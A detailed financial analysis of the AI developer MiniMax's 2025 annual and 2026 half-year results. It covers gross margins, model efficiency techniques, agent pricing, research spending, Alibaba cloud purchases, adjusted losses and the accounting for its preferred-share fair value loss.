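Gross margin rose from 12.2% in 2024 to 25.4% in 2025 because revenue grew faster (158.9%) than cost of sales (120.1%). In the annual report, MiniMax attributed the increase to "improved model and system efficiency" and better allocation of infrastructure. It did not give the cost of generating a token or a video, say how fully it used its rented machines, or estimate how much each factor contributed.

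The annual report has no margins for the two business lines either, but the draft prospectus does:

| Gross margin | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-native products | −380.2% | −8.1% | −23.5% | 4.7% |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 75.1% | 63.2% | 62.3% | 69.4% |
| Whole company | −24.7% | 12.2% | 2.6% | 23.3% |

In the first nine months of 2025, the apps generated 71% of revenue but only 14% of gross profit. The company's gross margin rose 20.7 percentage points from the same period of 2024. Improvement in the apps' margin contributed about 20 points and improvement in the platform's added 2, while a small shift in revenue towards the apps subtracted a little over 1.

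The user counts help to explain why the apps improved. These amounts are for nine months, divided by the average number of monthly active users:

| Per monthly active user | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App revenue | $0.93 | $1.38 | +49% |
| App cost of sales | $1.14 | $1.31 | +15% |

The apps moved from a gross loss to a small gross profit in large part because each user brought in more money, which MiniMax left out when it explained the margin in the annual report. The cost of serving each user rose. The company's claim of greater efficiency could still be true, since Hailuo AI supplied 46% of app revenue in the 2025 period and nothing a year earlier, and making a video takes far more computation than a line of chat. Without efficiency gains, the cost per user might have risen much more.

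### The margin by half-year

For the first half of 2026, MiniMax reported a gross margin of 17.9%, up from 12.1% in the first half of 2025, and attributed the rise to "improving infrastructure efficiency". It made no comparison with the second half of 2025. Subtraction gives that figure, as it did for revenue, along with those for the third and fourth quarters:

| $ million | H1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | H2 2025 | H1 2026 |
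|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.4 | 23.0 | 25.6 | 48.6 | 116.6 |
| Cost of sales | 26.7 | 14.2 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 95.8 |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% | 33.7% | 17.9% |

The gross margin almost tripled during 2025 and then nearly halved in the first half of 2026. Revenue in that half was $68.0 million higher than in the second half of 2025, but cost of sales was $63.5 million higher, so MiniMax kept less than 7 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as gross profit.

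The decline had already begun in the last quarter of 2025. Revenue was $2.6 million higher than in the third quarter, but costs were $3.8 million higher, so gross profit fell. The 25.4% margin that MiniMax announced in March 2026 combined a poor first half, a very good third quarter and a weaker fourth.

A comparison with the previous year can therefore mislead. 卜 (2026), in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*, took the rise from 12.1% to 17.9% as a sign that unit costs had improved, but also warned that more API calls could raise costs along with revenue. The warning fits the half-year figures better.

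The subtraction assumes that MiniMax classified its costs the same way throughout. The company can use the same rented machines for training and inference, so it has to divide the bill between research, which is by far the larger expense, and cost of sales. Moving $18.5 million from cost of sales to research in the first half of 2026, equal to about 6% of that half's research spending, would have raised the half's gross margin to 33.7%. Moving 6% of research spending from research to cost of sales in the second half of 2025 would have cut that half's margin to about 18%.

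There is no sign that MiniMax did either. It stated that its accounting policies for the half-year were consistent with those for 2025, apart from amended standards that had no material effect. It did make a small change during 2025, when it began to include staff costs in cost of sales. These came to $0.9 million and lowered the annual margin by about 1 percentage point.

The fourth-quarter figure is also more reliable than the one for the whole second half, because it doesn't depend on the unaudited accounts for the first half of 2025. It comes from subtracting the nine-month accounts prepared for the prospectus from the audited full-year accounts. With that quarter as the baseline, the margin still fell by about 12 points, from 29.7% to 17.9%.

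### Possible causes of the fall in 2026

The shift from apps to the Open Platform cannot explain the fall by itself, since the platform had much the higher margin. If both lines had kept their margins from the first nine months of 2025, the first half of 2026 would have looked like this:

- Apps: $42.6 million × 4.7% = $2.0 million of gross profit
- Platform: $73.9 million × 69.4% = $51.3 million of gross profit
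- Company: $53.3 million of gross profit, a margin of about 46%

Actual gross profit was $20.8 million, so the margin on at least one of the lines fell steeply. For the platform to have kept its 69.4% margin, the apps would have had to make a gross loss of $30.5 million, or 72 cents for every dollar of revenue. That is unlikely, because the apps had just reached a gross profit. If the apps' margin stayed at 4.7%, the platform's fell to about 25%. MiniMax has not published margins by line for 2026, but most plausibly the platform became much less profitable.

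One reason may be a change in what the platform sells. When a customer licenses a model and runs it on the customer's own systems, MiniMax earns a fee and doesn't pay for inference. A few such contracts could have supported the margin while the platform was small, with only about 2,500 customers using at least $50 worth of API calls in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the growth since then has probably come from API use and the Token Plan. MiniMax pays for the computing in both, and heavy use of a flat-rate plan raises that cost without bringing in extra revenue.

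Falling revenue per token could have had the same effect, even if each token became cheaper to produce. BriefGlance's *MiniMax: Soaring Revenue, a $1.87B Loss, and a Global AI Plan* reports that inference cost per token for the M2 models fell by more than 50% in early 2026. This figure is not in the annual report's review of the business, so it deserves some caution.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that MiniMax's cost per unit of output halved between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Cost of sales roughly tripled over that period, so output would have risen about sixfold. Revenue rose 2.4-fold, so revenue per unit would have fallen by about 60%. The gross margin would have fallen despite the doubling in efficiency, because revenue per unit fell more than cost per unit.

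MiniMax may also have rented computing power ahead of demand, which would have left machines partly idle. The accounts don't show how much of its capacity MiniMax used, so this is a guess.

### Using a small part of the model at a time

MiniMax makes inference cheaper mainly by using only part of a model for each token. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) but uses only 9.8 billion of them per token, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical paper on the models. A conventional model of the same size would use all of them and need about 23 times as much calculation.

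This design is called a mixture of experts. Each of M2's 62 layers contains 256 groups of parameters, called experts. In each layer, a small calculation scores the experts for each token, and the token passes through only the eight with the highest scores, which may differ from one token to the next.

All the experts still have to be in the chips' memory, because any token might use any of them. The design therefore reduces calculation much more than memory use, and it works best when many users share the same machines.

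Using many small experts also seems to improve the answers without extra computation. MiniMax tested this on two smaller models, each with 17.8 billion parameters and using 2 billion per token. One chose 2 experts out of 32, and the other chose 8 out of 128. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the model with 128 smaller experts scored 24.1, against 19.6 for the other.

M2 also saves time by predicting several tokens ahead. A language model normally has to run once for each token it writes. M2 has three small additional modules that draft the next few tokens, and the main model then checks the drafts in a single run. When the drafts are correct, M2 advances several tokens at once, with no loss of quality.

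These savings apply to language models. MiniMax has published much less about the cost of its video models, although Hailuo AI brought in about a third of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. The company says in its annual report that a faster version of Hailuo 2.3 can cut the cost of making videos in batches by up to 50%, but it doesn't make clear whether this is the customer's cost or its own.

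### The choice of attention in M2 and M3

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the text before it. With full attention, the model compares a new token with every earlier one, so the 100,000th token takes a thousand times as many comparisons as the 100th. Full attention therefore makes agents expensive to run, because they build up long records of their own work.

MiniMax's earlier models, Text-01 and M1, used less computation by combining full attention with a method called lightning attention. For M2, the company went back to full attention in every layer. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* explains that the hybrid models had seemed just as good on standard tests but, at larger scale, did clearly worse on problems requiring several steps of reasoning. The software for more efficient kinds of attention was also less mature. For example, it lacked built-in support for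 reusing calculations when several requests begin with the same text, as an agent's requests usually do.

MiniMax also tried a version of M2 in which some attention covered only a window of nearby text. It scored 85.6 on a general knowledge test, against 85.5 with full attention, but it did worse on long documents, scoring 72 instead of 90 on one test with 128,000 tokens of text. MiniMax accepted the higher running cost of full attention to avoid such drops in performance.

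M3, released in June 2026, uses a new method that the company calls MiniMax Sparse Attention. A small indexing component scores blocks of the earlier text for relevance. The model then applies exact attention only to the highest-scoring blocks and the block containing the current token. M3 does this in 57 of its 60 layers, according to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

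*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the method cut the attention calculation per token by a factor of 28.4 on a test model with 109 billion parameters. The gain in speed was smaller. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips, the paper shows the model reading the prompt 14.2 times faster and writing the answer 7.6 times faster. For M3 itself, MiniMax announced speed-ups of more than 9 times for reading and more than 15 times for writing, and said that each token takes one twentieth of the total calculation it took in the previous generation.

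The reductions in calculation are for a context of 1 million tokens, far longer than most requests. M2 could handle only 192,000, so its customers were not sending million-token requests. A post on X about M3, reproduced by TraeAI, gives a better idea of the saving in more ordinary use. According to the post, attention took about 30% of the time needed to write each token in the previous generation and takes about 5% in M3. If the rest of the work took the same amount of time, the total time per token would have fallen by about 26%.

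The computation outside attention grew, because M3 is a larger model. It has about 428 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token, more than twice as many as M2 uses. For a short question, where attention is a small share of the computation, M3 probably costs more to run than M2.

The indexing component still has to scan every earlier token, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, so the cost still grows with the length of the text. MiniMax also acknowledges a remaining gap in quality when the model retrieves information from very long texts. M3 arrived too late to affect the margin for the first half of 2026 much.

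### Four agents for $10,000

The annual report says running four M2.5 agents for a year costs $10,000, but at a dollar an hour for 100 tokens a second, it would cost $35,040. MiniMax's launch post for the model also gave a lower price, which the annual report omits, of 30 cents an hour at 50 tokens a second. The same 35,040 hours would cost $10,512 at that price.

The $10,000 is therefore the price of the slower service, rounded down. The hourly price falls by more than half because the slower version produces half as many tokens per hour and each token costs half as much. In a year, the four agents produce about 6.3 billion tokens of output with the slower version, instead of 12.6 billion with the faster one.

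These are the prices customers pay, and MiniMax has not published its own cost of providing an hour of M2.5. The hourly figures also assume fairly little input. The faster version costs $2.40 per million output tokens and $0.30 per million input tokens. An hour of continuous output produces 360,000 tokens and costs 86 cents, which leaves 14 cents of the dollar for about 450,000 input tokens.

Working agents read much more than that. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens and 22.8 minutes per task. At 100 tokens a second, it could have written at most 137,000 tokens in that time, so at least 96% of the total was text it read. At the faster version's list prices, this usage costs between $2.80 and $3.50 an hour. A discount for text the model has already processed could bring the price back to about a dollar or less.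 The launch post says M2.5 can reuse such text but gives no price for it.

The "37% efficiency improvement" over M2.1 that MiniMax cites in the annual report comes from the same test. The average time per task fell from 31.3 to 22.8 minutes, a 37% increase in speed. The number of tokens fell by only 5%, so a customer paying by the token would have saved little.

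## What the company spent, and the $251 million adjusted loss

MiniMax's gross profit of $20.1 million in 2025 had to cover three kinds of expense that together came to $341.5 million, 17 times as much:

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 189.0 | 252.8 | +33.8% |
| Selling and distribution | 87.0 | 51.9 | −40.3% |
| Administration | 14.4 | 36.8 | +155.9% |
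| Total | 290.4 | 341.5 | +17.6% |

Research spending rose by $63.8 million, and a $35.1 million cut in selling expenses offset more than half of that.

### Research: computing power and staff

Research and development spending covers experiments and researchers' pay as well as training. MiniMax counted all of this spending towards its 2025 loss. Some companies instead record part of their development spending as an asset and spread the cost over several years.

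In note 7 to the accounts, MiniMax gives its research costs without staff and depreciation. Subtracting them from the total leaves the rest:

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research costs other than staff and depreciation | 143.8 | 194.2 | +35.0% |
| Research staff and depreciation | 45.2 | 58.6 | +29.8% |

Depreciation for the whole company was only $2.7 million in 2025, so research staff cost at least $55.9 million.

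Nearly all of MiniMax's research spending other than staff and depreciation goes to rented computing power. The company wrote in its draft prospectus that cloud services for training cost 460.8% of revenue in 2024, or about $141 million, which was 98% of that spending. If the proportion was the same in 2025, training used about $190 million of computing power, or $520,000 a day.

These figures support the company's explanation that research spending rose mainly because of training. Costs other than staff and depreciation accounted for 79% of the year's increase.

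Research spending rose to $72.5 million in the fourth quarter, from an average of $60.1 million in the first three. Training cost about $142 million in the first nine months, or $47 million a quarter, and the annual total leaves at most $52 million for the fourth quarter. Most of the increase in research spending therefore came from something else, probably share-based pay, which across the whole company was $15.5 million in the fourth quarter, after $8.6 million in the previous nine months.

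### Purchases from Alibaba

Alibaba, a shareholder and customer of MiniMax, also sells it computing power. MiniMax bought $75.9 million of services from Alibaba in 2025, up from $9.4 million in 2024. The annual accounts do not specify the services, but MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) identifies them as cloud services. It lists the 2024 amount as $10.0 million and does not explain the difference.

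Alibaba was probably MiniMax's largest supplier in 2025. MiniMax says its largest supplier accounted for 23.3% of purchases, and Alibaba's $75.9 million is about 24% of the year's operating costs excluding staff and depreciation.

The growth came partly from MiniMax's shift toward Alibaba as a supplier. Alibaba provided about 6% of MiniMax's computing power by cost in 2024, counting both training and inference, and about 32% in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax wrote in the draft prospectus that it needed more computing power for both purposes, and that it had increased Alibaba's share because of price, technical compatibility and reliability. It did not say how Alibaba's service was divided between training and inference.

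Buying from Alibaba, a large shareholder, creates a conflict of interest because Alibaba gains from a high price while MiniMax's other shareholders bear most of the cost. MiniMax says it pays Alibaba's standard rates, which are comparable to those of other providers. Its internal rules require staff to check prices against at least two independent suppliers. The stock exchange requires an annual review of such dealings, but this rule did not apply to 2025 because MiniMax was not yet listed.

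At the end of 2025 MiniMax owed Alibaba $29.0 million, half of everything it owed to trade suppliers. MiniMax normally pays suppliers within 30 to 90 days, but this debt was larger than its $17.6 million of purchases from Alibaba in the last quarter. It may have paid some invoices with bank acceptance bills, which are promises of later payment guaranteed by a bank. The accounts show that it had such bills outstanding, but not who held them.

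In the first half of 2026 MiniMax bought another $75.6 million of cloud services from Alibaba, almost as much as in the whole of 2025. In August it asked shareholders for higher annual limits on these purchases:

| $ million | Original limit | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 115 | 300 |
| 2027 | 125 | 400 |
| 2028 | 135 | 500 |

MiniMax had agreed to the original limits eight months earlier. The new limit for 2026 would allow purchases of $224 million in the second half, three times as much as in the first. Alibaba cannot vote on the proposal.

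### Selling and administration

Selling expenses are mostly advertising and other promotion for the apps. MiniMax spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, or $3.89 for every dollar of app revenue. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent $36.2 million, or 95 cents per dollar.

MiniMax attributed the reduction to "organic growth and user referrals", meaning that people found the apps without advertising. The user figures are consistent with this. Average monthly active users rose from 19.1 million in 2024 to 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, despite the lower spending. But some of those users may have come through the previous year's advertising.

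Judging by the quarterly figures, MiniMax may have cut selling expenses too much. They fell from an average of $16.4 million a quarter in the first half of 2025 to $6.5 million in the third quarter. App revenue then fell by about 10% in the fourth quarter, while selling expenses almost doubled to $12.6 million. Less advertising could have reduced sales after a delay, but two quarters are too few to establish that.

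Administrative expenses rose by $22.4 million in 2025, including $6.9 million for preparing the share listing. Without the listing costs, they still more than doubled, to $29.9 million. The company cited a larger staff and more share-based pay.

Employees across all departments cost $84.3 million in 2025, up from $54.6 million. Excluding share-based pay, the cost rose 26%, from about $47.8 million to $60.3 million.

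### From gross profit to the adjusted loss

The adjusted net loss can be built up from gross profit in a few steps. The operating loss in this table is a calculated subtotal that MiniMax does not publish:

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 20.1 |
| Research, selling and administration | −290.4 | −341.5 |
| **Operating loss** | **−286.6** | **−321.4** |
| Share-based pay added back | 6.8 | 24.0 |
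| Listing expenses added back | – | 6.9 |
| **Operating loss after add-backs** | **−279.8** | **−290.5** |
| Other income | 36.2 | 40.4 |
| Interest and unpaid customer bills | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| **Adjusted net loss** | **−244.2** | **−250.9** |

Adding an expense back means calculating the loss as if the company had not incurred it. The adjusted measure also leaves out the fair value loss on investors' shares, which does not appear in the table.

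Other income has little to do with selling AI services. In 2025 it consisted of $27.3 million in gains on investment products, $9.4 million in interest, $2.3 million in currency gains and $1.4 million in smaller items. MiniMax earned most of it by investing money it had raised from shareholders but not yet spent.

The adjusted loss grew by $6.6 million in 2025, but it fell from 800% of revenue in 2024 to 317% in 2025, entirely because revenue rose. If the loss had stayed the same in dollars, it would have fallen to 309% of revenue.

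### How useful the adjusted loss is

MiniMax says the measure makes it easier to compare operating performance across periods and companies. In the draft prospectus, MiniMax also said that certain expenses could otherwise distort underlying trends, and that its managers use the measure to make decisions.

The argument for leaving out listing expenses is reasonable, because a company normally goes public once and the cost has little to do with its regular business. MiniMax had another $5.7 million of these expenses in the first half of 2026, when it completed the listing.

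The case for leaving out share-based pay is weaker. MiniMax gives employees options, rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. An outside valuer estimates the options' value when the company grants them, and MiniMax spreads that value over the time the employee must stay to earn them, typically four to six years. If an employee receives options worth $400,000 and earns them evenly over four years, the company records an expense of $100,000 a year without paying any cash.

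The expense can also be uneven. Almost two thirds of the 2025 total fell in the last quarter, so excluding the expense makes that quarter easier to compare with the others. But options are part of employees' pay. Without them, MiniMax would probably have to offer higher salaries, which would increase the adjusted loss.

Shareholders bear the cost because employees can buy shares at a very low price. The options outstanding at the end of 2025 covered 20.9 million shares, and employees pay at most $0.80 for each. Investors paid $21.17 a share in the January 2026 offering, and at that price the options were worth about $430 million.

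MiniMax issued these 20.9 million shares to a trust before the listing, so exercising the options will not reduce other shareholders' percentage stakes any further. The dilution fell mainly on earlier shareholders. A second plan allows awards of up to 18.6 million more shares, which would dilute investors who bought in or after the listing if the shares were newly issued. MiniMax had made no awards under that plan by the time of the annual report.

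The amount added back is likely to stay large. The outstanding options were worth about $184 million when MiniMax granted them, and the company recorded about $35 million of share-based pay from 2022 to 2025. That leaves roughly $150 million to record in later years if the employees stay. The expense was $28.2 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Investment income distorts the measure in the opposite way, because MiniMax includes it. Other income was $40.4 million in 2025, twice the gross profit. A company with the same products, customers and costs but less money in the bank would have reported a larger adjusted loss.

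MiniMax also treats changes in market value inconsistently. It leaves out losses from the rising value of investors' shares but keeps gains from the rising value of its own investments. This is partly justified because the company can sell its investments for cash, while the liability for investors' shares disappeared at the listing without any payment. But neither item measures how well the AI business is doing.

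A better measure of the business would include share-based pay and leave out both investment income and listing expenses. On that basis, the loss was $314.5 million in 2025, a quarter larger than the company's adjusted loss. It grew by 9.7% from 2024, compared with 2.7% for the adjusted loss.

### Did research become more efficient?

MiniMax's research spending grew 33.8% in 2025, while its revenue grew 158.9%. The company described this difference as "demonstrating our improved research and development efficiency", but the two growth rates do not establish that.

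MiniMax's revenue grew faster than its research spending in percentage terms in 2025, but it started from a much smaller amount, so the gap between the two widened. Revenue rose by $48.5 million and research spending by $63.8 million.

A similar claim in the draft prospectus has the same problem. MiniMax credited better training efficiency and infrastructure for a fall in the cost of cloud services for training from 530.0% of revenue in the first nine months of 2024 to 266.5% in the same months of 2025. The cost itself rose by about 38%, and its share of revenue fell because revenue grew faster. If the cost had stayed flat, its share would have fallen to 193%.

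There is also a delay between research and the revenue it produces, so it makes more sense to compare revenue with research spending in the previous period. In this table, the annual columns use the previous year's research and the half-year columns use the previous half-year's:

| | 2024 | 2025 | H2 2025 | H1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research as a share of the same period's revenue | 619% | 320% | 264% | 255% |
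| Revenue per dollar of earlier research | $0.44 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.91 |
| Gross profit per dollar of earlier research | $0.05 | $0.11 | $0.13 | $0.16 |

Revenue per dollar of earlier research spending fell slightly in 2025, the year for which MiniMax claimed an improvement. It more than doubled in the first half of 2026, when customers were using the M2 models that the company had developed in 2025. That increase is better evidence for the claim than anything in the annual results, although the assumed delay of one period between research and revenue is only an approximation.

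Gross profit is a stricter test than revenue because it subtracts the cost of inference. Gross profit per dollar of earlier research improved throughout, but was still only 16 cents in the first half of 2026.

None of these ratios measures research efficiency directly, since revenue also depends on prices, competition and marketing. A direct test would compare the cost of training two equally capable models at different times, but MiniMax did not offer such a comparison. Its research may well have become more efficient, but the accounts are not enough to confirm it.

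### Spending in the first half of 2026

MiniMax spent more on research in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its adjusted loss was also larger than for the whole of that year. The figures for the second half of 2025 again come from subtraction:

| $ million | H1 2025 | H2 2025 | H1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| Research and development | 124.3 | 128.4 | 296.9 |
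| Selling and distribution | 32.8 | 19.1 | 27.0 |
| Administration | 14.8 | 22.0 | 30.2 |
| **Operating loss** | **168.3** | **153.1** | **333.3** |
| Share-based pay and listing expenses | 9.6 | 21.3 | 33.9 |
| Other income less small charges | 20.0 | 19.6 | 6.3 |
| **Adjusted net loss** | **138.7** | **112.1** | **293.0** |

The adjusted loss shrank in the second half of 2025, then grew by $180.9 million in the following six months. Higher research spending accounted for $168.4 million of that increase. MiniMax again attributed the higher spending mainly to training. It also repeated its claim that its research had become more efficient, on the grounds that research spending had grown by 138.8% from the first half of 2025 while revenue had grown by 283.1%. In dollars, however, research spending rose by twice as much as revenue.

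MiniMax did not report the costs of research staff and computing power separately in these results, but all 568 employees together cost $68.9 million, including share-based pay. Even if all of them had worked in research, other research costs would have been at least $224 million, more than in all of 2025.

Selling expenses were 17.9% lower than in the first half of 2025, a fall MiniMax again attributed to organic growth, but 42% higher than in the second half of 2025. Administrative expenses grew by 38% over the same six months. The company's reasons for their growth from a year earlier included more staff, more share-based pay and higher fees to outside advisers.

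Other income fell to $8.0 million because the company kept less money in investment products. This made the adjusted loss look worse than the performance of the business itself. The adjusted loss rose from 231% of revenue in the second half of 2025 to 251% in the first half of 2026. The loss including share-based pay but excluding investment income and listing expenses fell from 307% of revenue to 281% over the same period.

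The 2026 expenses also exclude most of the cost of the roughly $76 million of equipment MiniMax added during the half-year. MiniMax will record the remaining cost as an expense in later periods, as the equipment ages.

Research spending is likely to rise much further. MiniMax plans to spend about $1.6 billion of the money it raised in July 2026 on AI infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027, which it calculates as an additional $92.6 million a month. Research spending averaged $49.5 million a month in the first half of 2026, so the monthly total could nearly triple. Some of the money may go into equipment, in which case MiniMax would record the expense more slowly than it spends the cash.

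## Why the reported loss was $1.87 billion

MiniMax lost $1,871.6 million in 2025. Of that, $1,589.9 million (85%) was a fair value loss, a charge for the rise in value of shares the company had sold to investors before its listing.

MiniMax's reported loss rose 302% in 2025. Without the fair value loss, it would have risen 12%, from $251.1 million in 2024 to $281.8 million.

### What the investors held

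MiniMax raised about $1.55 billion between 2021 and August 2025 by selling seven series of convertible redeemable preferred shares. "Convertible" means the holder can exchange each preferred share for an ordinary one, which MiniMax's investors could do at any time. "Redeemable" means the holder can require the company to buy the share back. The investors also had rights to information and to appoint directors, as well as liquidation preferences, which put them ahead of ordinary shareholders if the company is wound up.

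An ordinary shareholder who wants to get out has to find a buyer, because the company never has to return the money. A shareholder with a right of redemption can make the company pay cash for the shares. Under IAS 32, the IFRS standard that separates liabilities from equity, such shares are generally liabilities, even though they are legally called shares.

In June 2025, just before MiniMax first applied to list, the investors agreed to suspend their redemption rights. The rights would end permanently only when the company listed. On 31 December the listing was nine days away, so the preferred shares remained classified as liabilities.

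### How a higher valuation becomes a loss

A second standard, IFRS 9, governs how a company measures such a liability afterwards. A convertible share combines a debt with an option to acquire ordinary shares. The company can value the two parts separately or choose at the outset to carry the whole share at fair value, the price it would fetch between willing parties. MiniMax chose the second method. Valuing the parts separately would also have produced losses as the company became more valuable, because the conversion options did not qualify as equity and MiniMax would have had to revalue them.

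In a simplified case, an investor pays $100 for preferred shares, and the company records $100 of cash and a $100 liability. A year later, the business has doubled in value and the shares would sell for $200. The liability is now $200 but the company's cash is still $100, so it records a $100 loss even though it has paid nothing to anyone.

The loss appears because the accounts record the rise in the value of the investor's shares as a larger liability, but don't record the matching rise in the value of the business as an asset. The business became more valuable because of its models, staff and prospects, and IFRS does not let a company add that kind of increase to its assets. If the investor had bought ordinary shares, the company would have recorded $100 of equity and never revalued it.

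The one exception under IFRS is that changes in value caused by the company's own credit risk are left out of the income statement. MiniMax judged that part insignificant and included the whole increase in its loss.

### How the liability grew

The liability increased each year both because MiniMax sold more preferred shares and because the existing ones became more valuable:

| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
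|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability at start of year | 34.7 | 145.2 | 629.0 | 1,581.9 |
| New shares sold | 50.0 | 307.0 | 739.6 | 426.3 |
| Rise in value | 60.5 | 176.8 | 213.4 | 1,589.4 |
| **Liability at end of year** | **145.2** | **629.0** | **1,581.9** | **3,597.6** |

Only the third line counts as a loss, and it added $1,589.4 million to the total MiniMax reported for 2025. The second line is the $426.3 million in cash that the preferred shares brought in that year.

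The fair value loss in the income statement is $0.5 million larger than the rise in the table because it also covers a small issue of convertible bonds. MiniMax sold those bonds for 100 million yuan in May 2024 and bought them back for 105 million yuan a year later.

Most of the 2025 charge fell in the last three months. MiniMax's *Accountants' Report on Historical Financial Information* puts the fair value loss for the first nine months at $313.5 million. Together with the half-year figures, that gives:

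| | Fair value loss, $ million |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 253.9 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 59.6 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,276.4 |
| First half of 2026 | 31.0 |

MiniMax sold no preferred shares in the fourth quarter, so the entire increase in the liability that quarter came from revaluation. The fourth-quarter charge was 16 times the company's revenue for the full year. MiniMax attributed the larger annual loss to "continued increases in our valuation", which is accurate but omits that four fifths of the fair value loss came in the final quarter.

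### Valuing shares that nobody trades

MiniMax's shares had no market price before the listing, so the company estimated their value with the back-solve method. This method takes the price investors recently paid for one kind of share and works out what that price implies the whole company is worth.

Multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares would overstate the company's value, because a preferred share is worth more than an ordinary one. For example, a company might have 10 ordinary shares and 10 preferred shares, with each preferred share entitled to $10 from a sale before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The company is equally likely to sell for $100 or $300. At $100, the preferred shareholders receive everything, or $10 a share. At $300, they convert to ordinary shares, and every share receives $15. A preferred share is therefore worth $12.50 on average,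 and an ordinary share $7.50. An investor who pays $12.50 for a preferred share values the company at $200, but multiplying that price by all 20 shares would give $250.

After finding the total, MiniMax used an allocation model to divide it among the different series. Dividing each series' liability by its number of shares gives the results:

| Value per share, $ | Price paid | End of 2024 | September 2025 | End of 2025 |
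|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | 1.69 | 9.50 | 11.66 | 20.99 |
| Pre-A | 4.22 | 9.86 | 12.12 | 20.99 |
| A | 6.91 | 10.37 | 12.73 | 20.99 |
| A+ | 8.81 | 10.95 | 13.28 | 20.99 |
| Pre-B | 10.46 | 11.99 | 13.96 | 20.99 |
| Pre-B+ | 12.28 | 13.06 | 14.61 | 20.99 |
| Pre-B++ | 15.14 | – | 15.32 | 20.99 |

Until September 2025 the later series were worth more per share, probably because their holders had paid more and had more to recover if the company did badly. By the end of December the difference had disappeared, because every preferred share was due to become one ordinary share in nine days and the preference was worth almost nothing.

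The earliest investors gained the most from this. The Angel series cost $31 million and was worth $385 million at the end of 2025. The Pre-B++ investors, who invested in August, had gained 39% four months later.

### Where $20.99 came from

MiniMax does not state which share price it used for the year-end valuation, but the offer price in the January listing fits almost exactly. The company had 171.4 million preferred shares, according to the *Share Capital* chapter of its draft prospectus. The calculation is:

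- Liability per share: $3,597.6 million ÷ 171.4 million = $20.99
- Offer price: HK$165 = $21.20 at the year-end exchange rate
- Offer price less a 1% discount: $21.20 × 0.99 = $20.99

The exchange rate comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. The Hong Kong dollar fell slightly in the following days, so the same HK$165 was worth $21.17 at the listing.

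The 1% is a discount for lack of marketability. A share that its owner cannot yet sell is worth less than an identical one on a stock exchange, because the price may fall while the owner waits. MiniMax estimated the discount from the cost of a put option, which protects against such a fall by giving its holder the right to sell at a fixed price. The option costs more when the wait is longer or the share price is more volatile.

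MiniMax's discount was 22% at the end of 2022, 23% a year later and 24% at the end of 2024. It fell to 15% in September 2025 and 1% in December, when only days of the wait remained. MiniMax's assumed volatility also fell, from 71% at the end of 2024 to 24% at the end of 2025.

The smaller discount accounts for roughly half of the year's fair value loss. If MiniMax had still taken 24% off the offer price at the end of 2025, the liability would have been about $836 million lower. Much of the loss therefore reflects how close the shares were to being saleable, as well as a higher valuation of the business.

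The reported loss also depended on the offer price. On 31 December MiniMax had announced only a range, from HK$151 to HK$165. Each Hong Kong dollar in the price added about $21.8 million to the liability. The 2025 loss would have been about $153 million smaller at the middle of the range and about $305 million smaller at the bottom.

A sensitivity table in MiniMax's valuation note seems to conflict with this arithmetic. It lists the effect of a change of "1" in the discount as $0.6 million, but a full percentage point off a $3.6 billion liability would be about $36 million. The figure makes more sense if the change is 1% of the discount itself, from 1% to 1.01%, which would be worth about $0.4 million. The 2024 figure of $4.0 million is also about the right size if read this way.

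The fair value loss was by far the largest expense, but Ernst & Young did not include the valuation among its key audit matters, the areas it considered most significant in the audit. This may be because the offer price left much less to estimate than in earlier years.

### The conversion in January 2026

When the share offering closed, all 171.4 million preferred shares automatically became ordinary shares. MiniMax moved the liability into equity and paid the holders nothing.

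The company revalued the shares one last time and booked a loss of $31.0 million in the first half of 2026. Removing the 1% discount accounts for the loss. The value per share rose about 18 cents, from $20.99 to $21.17, which comes to $31 million on 171.4 million shares. At a constant exchange rate, the loss would have been about $36 million.

MiniMax recorded no gain in its income statement when the $3.63 billion liability moved into equity, so the move did not cancel the earlier charges. Fair value losses from 2022 to 2025 came to $2.04 billion, about three quarters of the accumulated losses on the balance sheet at the end of 2025.

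MiniMax avoided a much larger reported loss because its preferred shares converted before trading began. The shares closed their first day at HK$345, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026). Valuing the preferred shares at that price instead of HK$165 would have added about $4.0 billion to the loss.

By 2 March, when MiniMax published its annual results, its share price was about HK$752.50 (roughly $96.50), based on Zhu's report that the shares rose 9.1% the next day to close at HK$821. At that price, the preferred shares would have been worth $16.5 billion. If they had still been a liability, the rise in the share price would have forced MiniMax to record a further loss of nearly $13 billion, more than 160 times its 2025 revenue.

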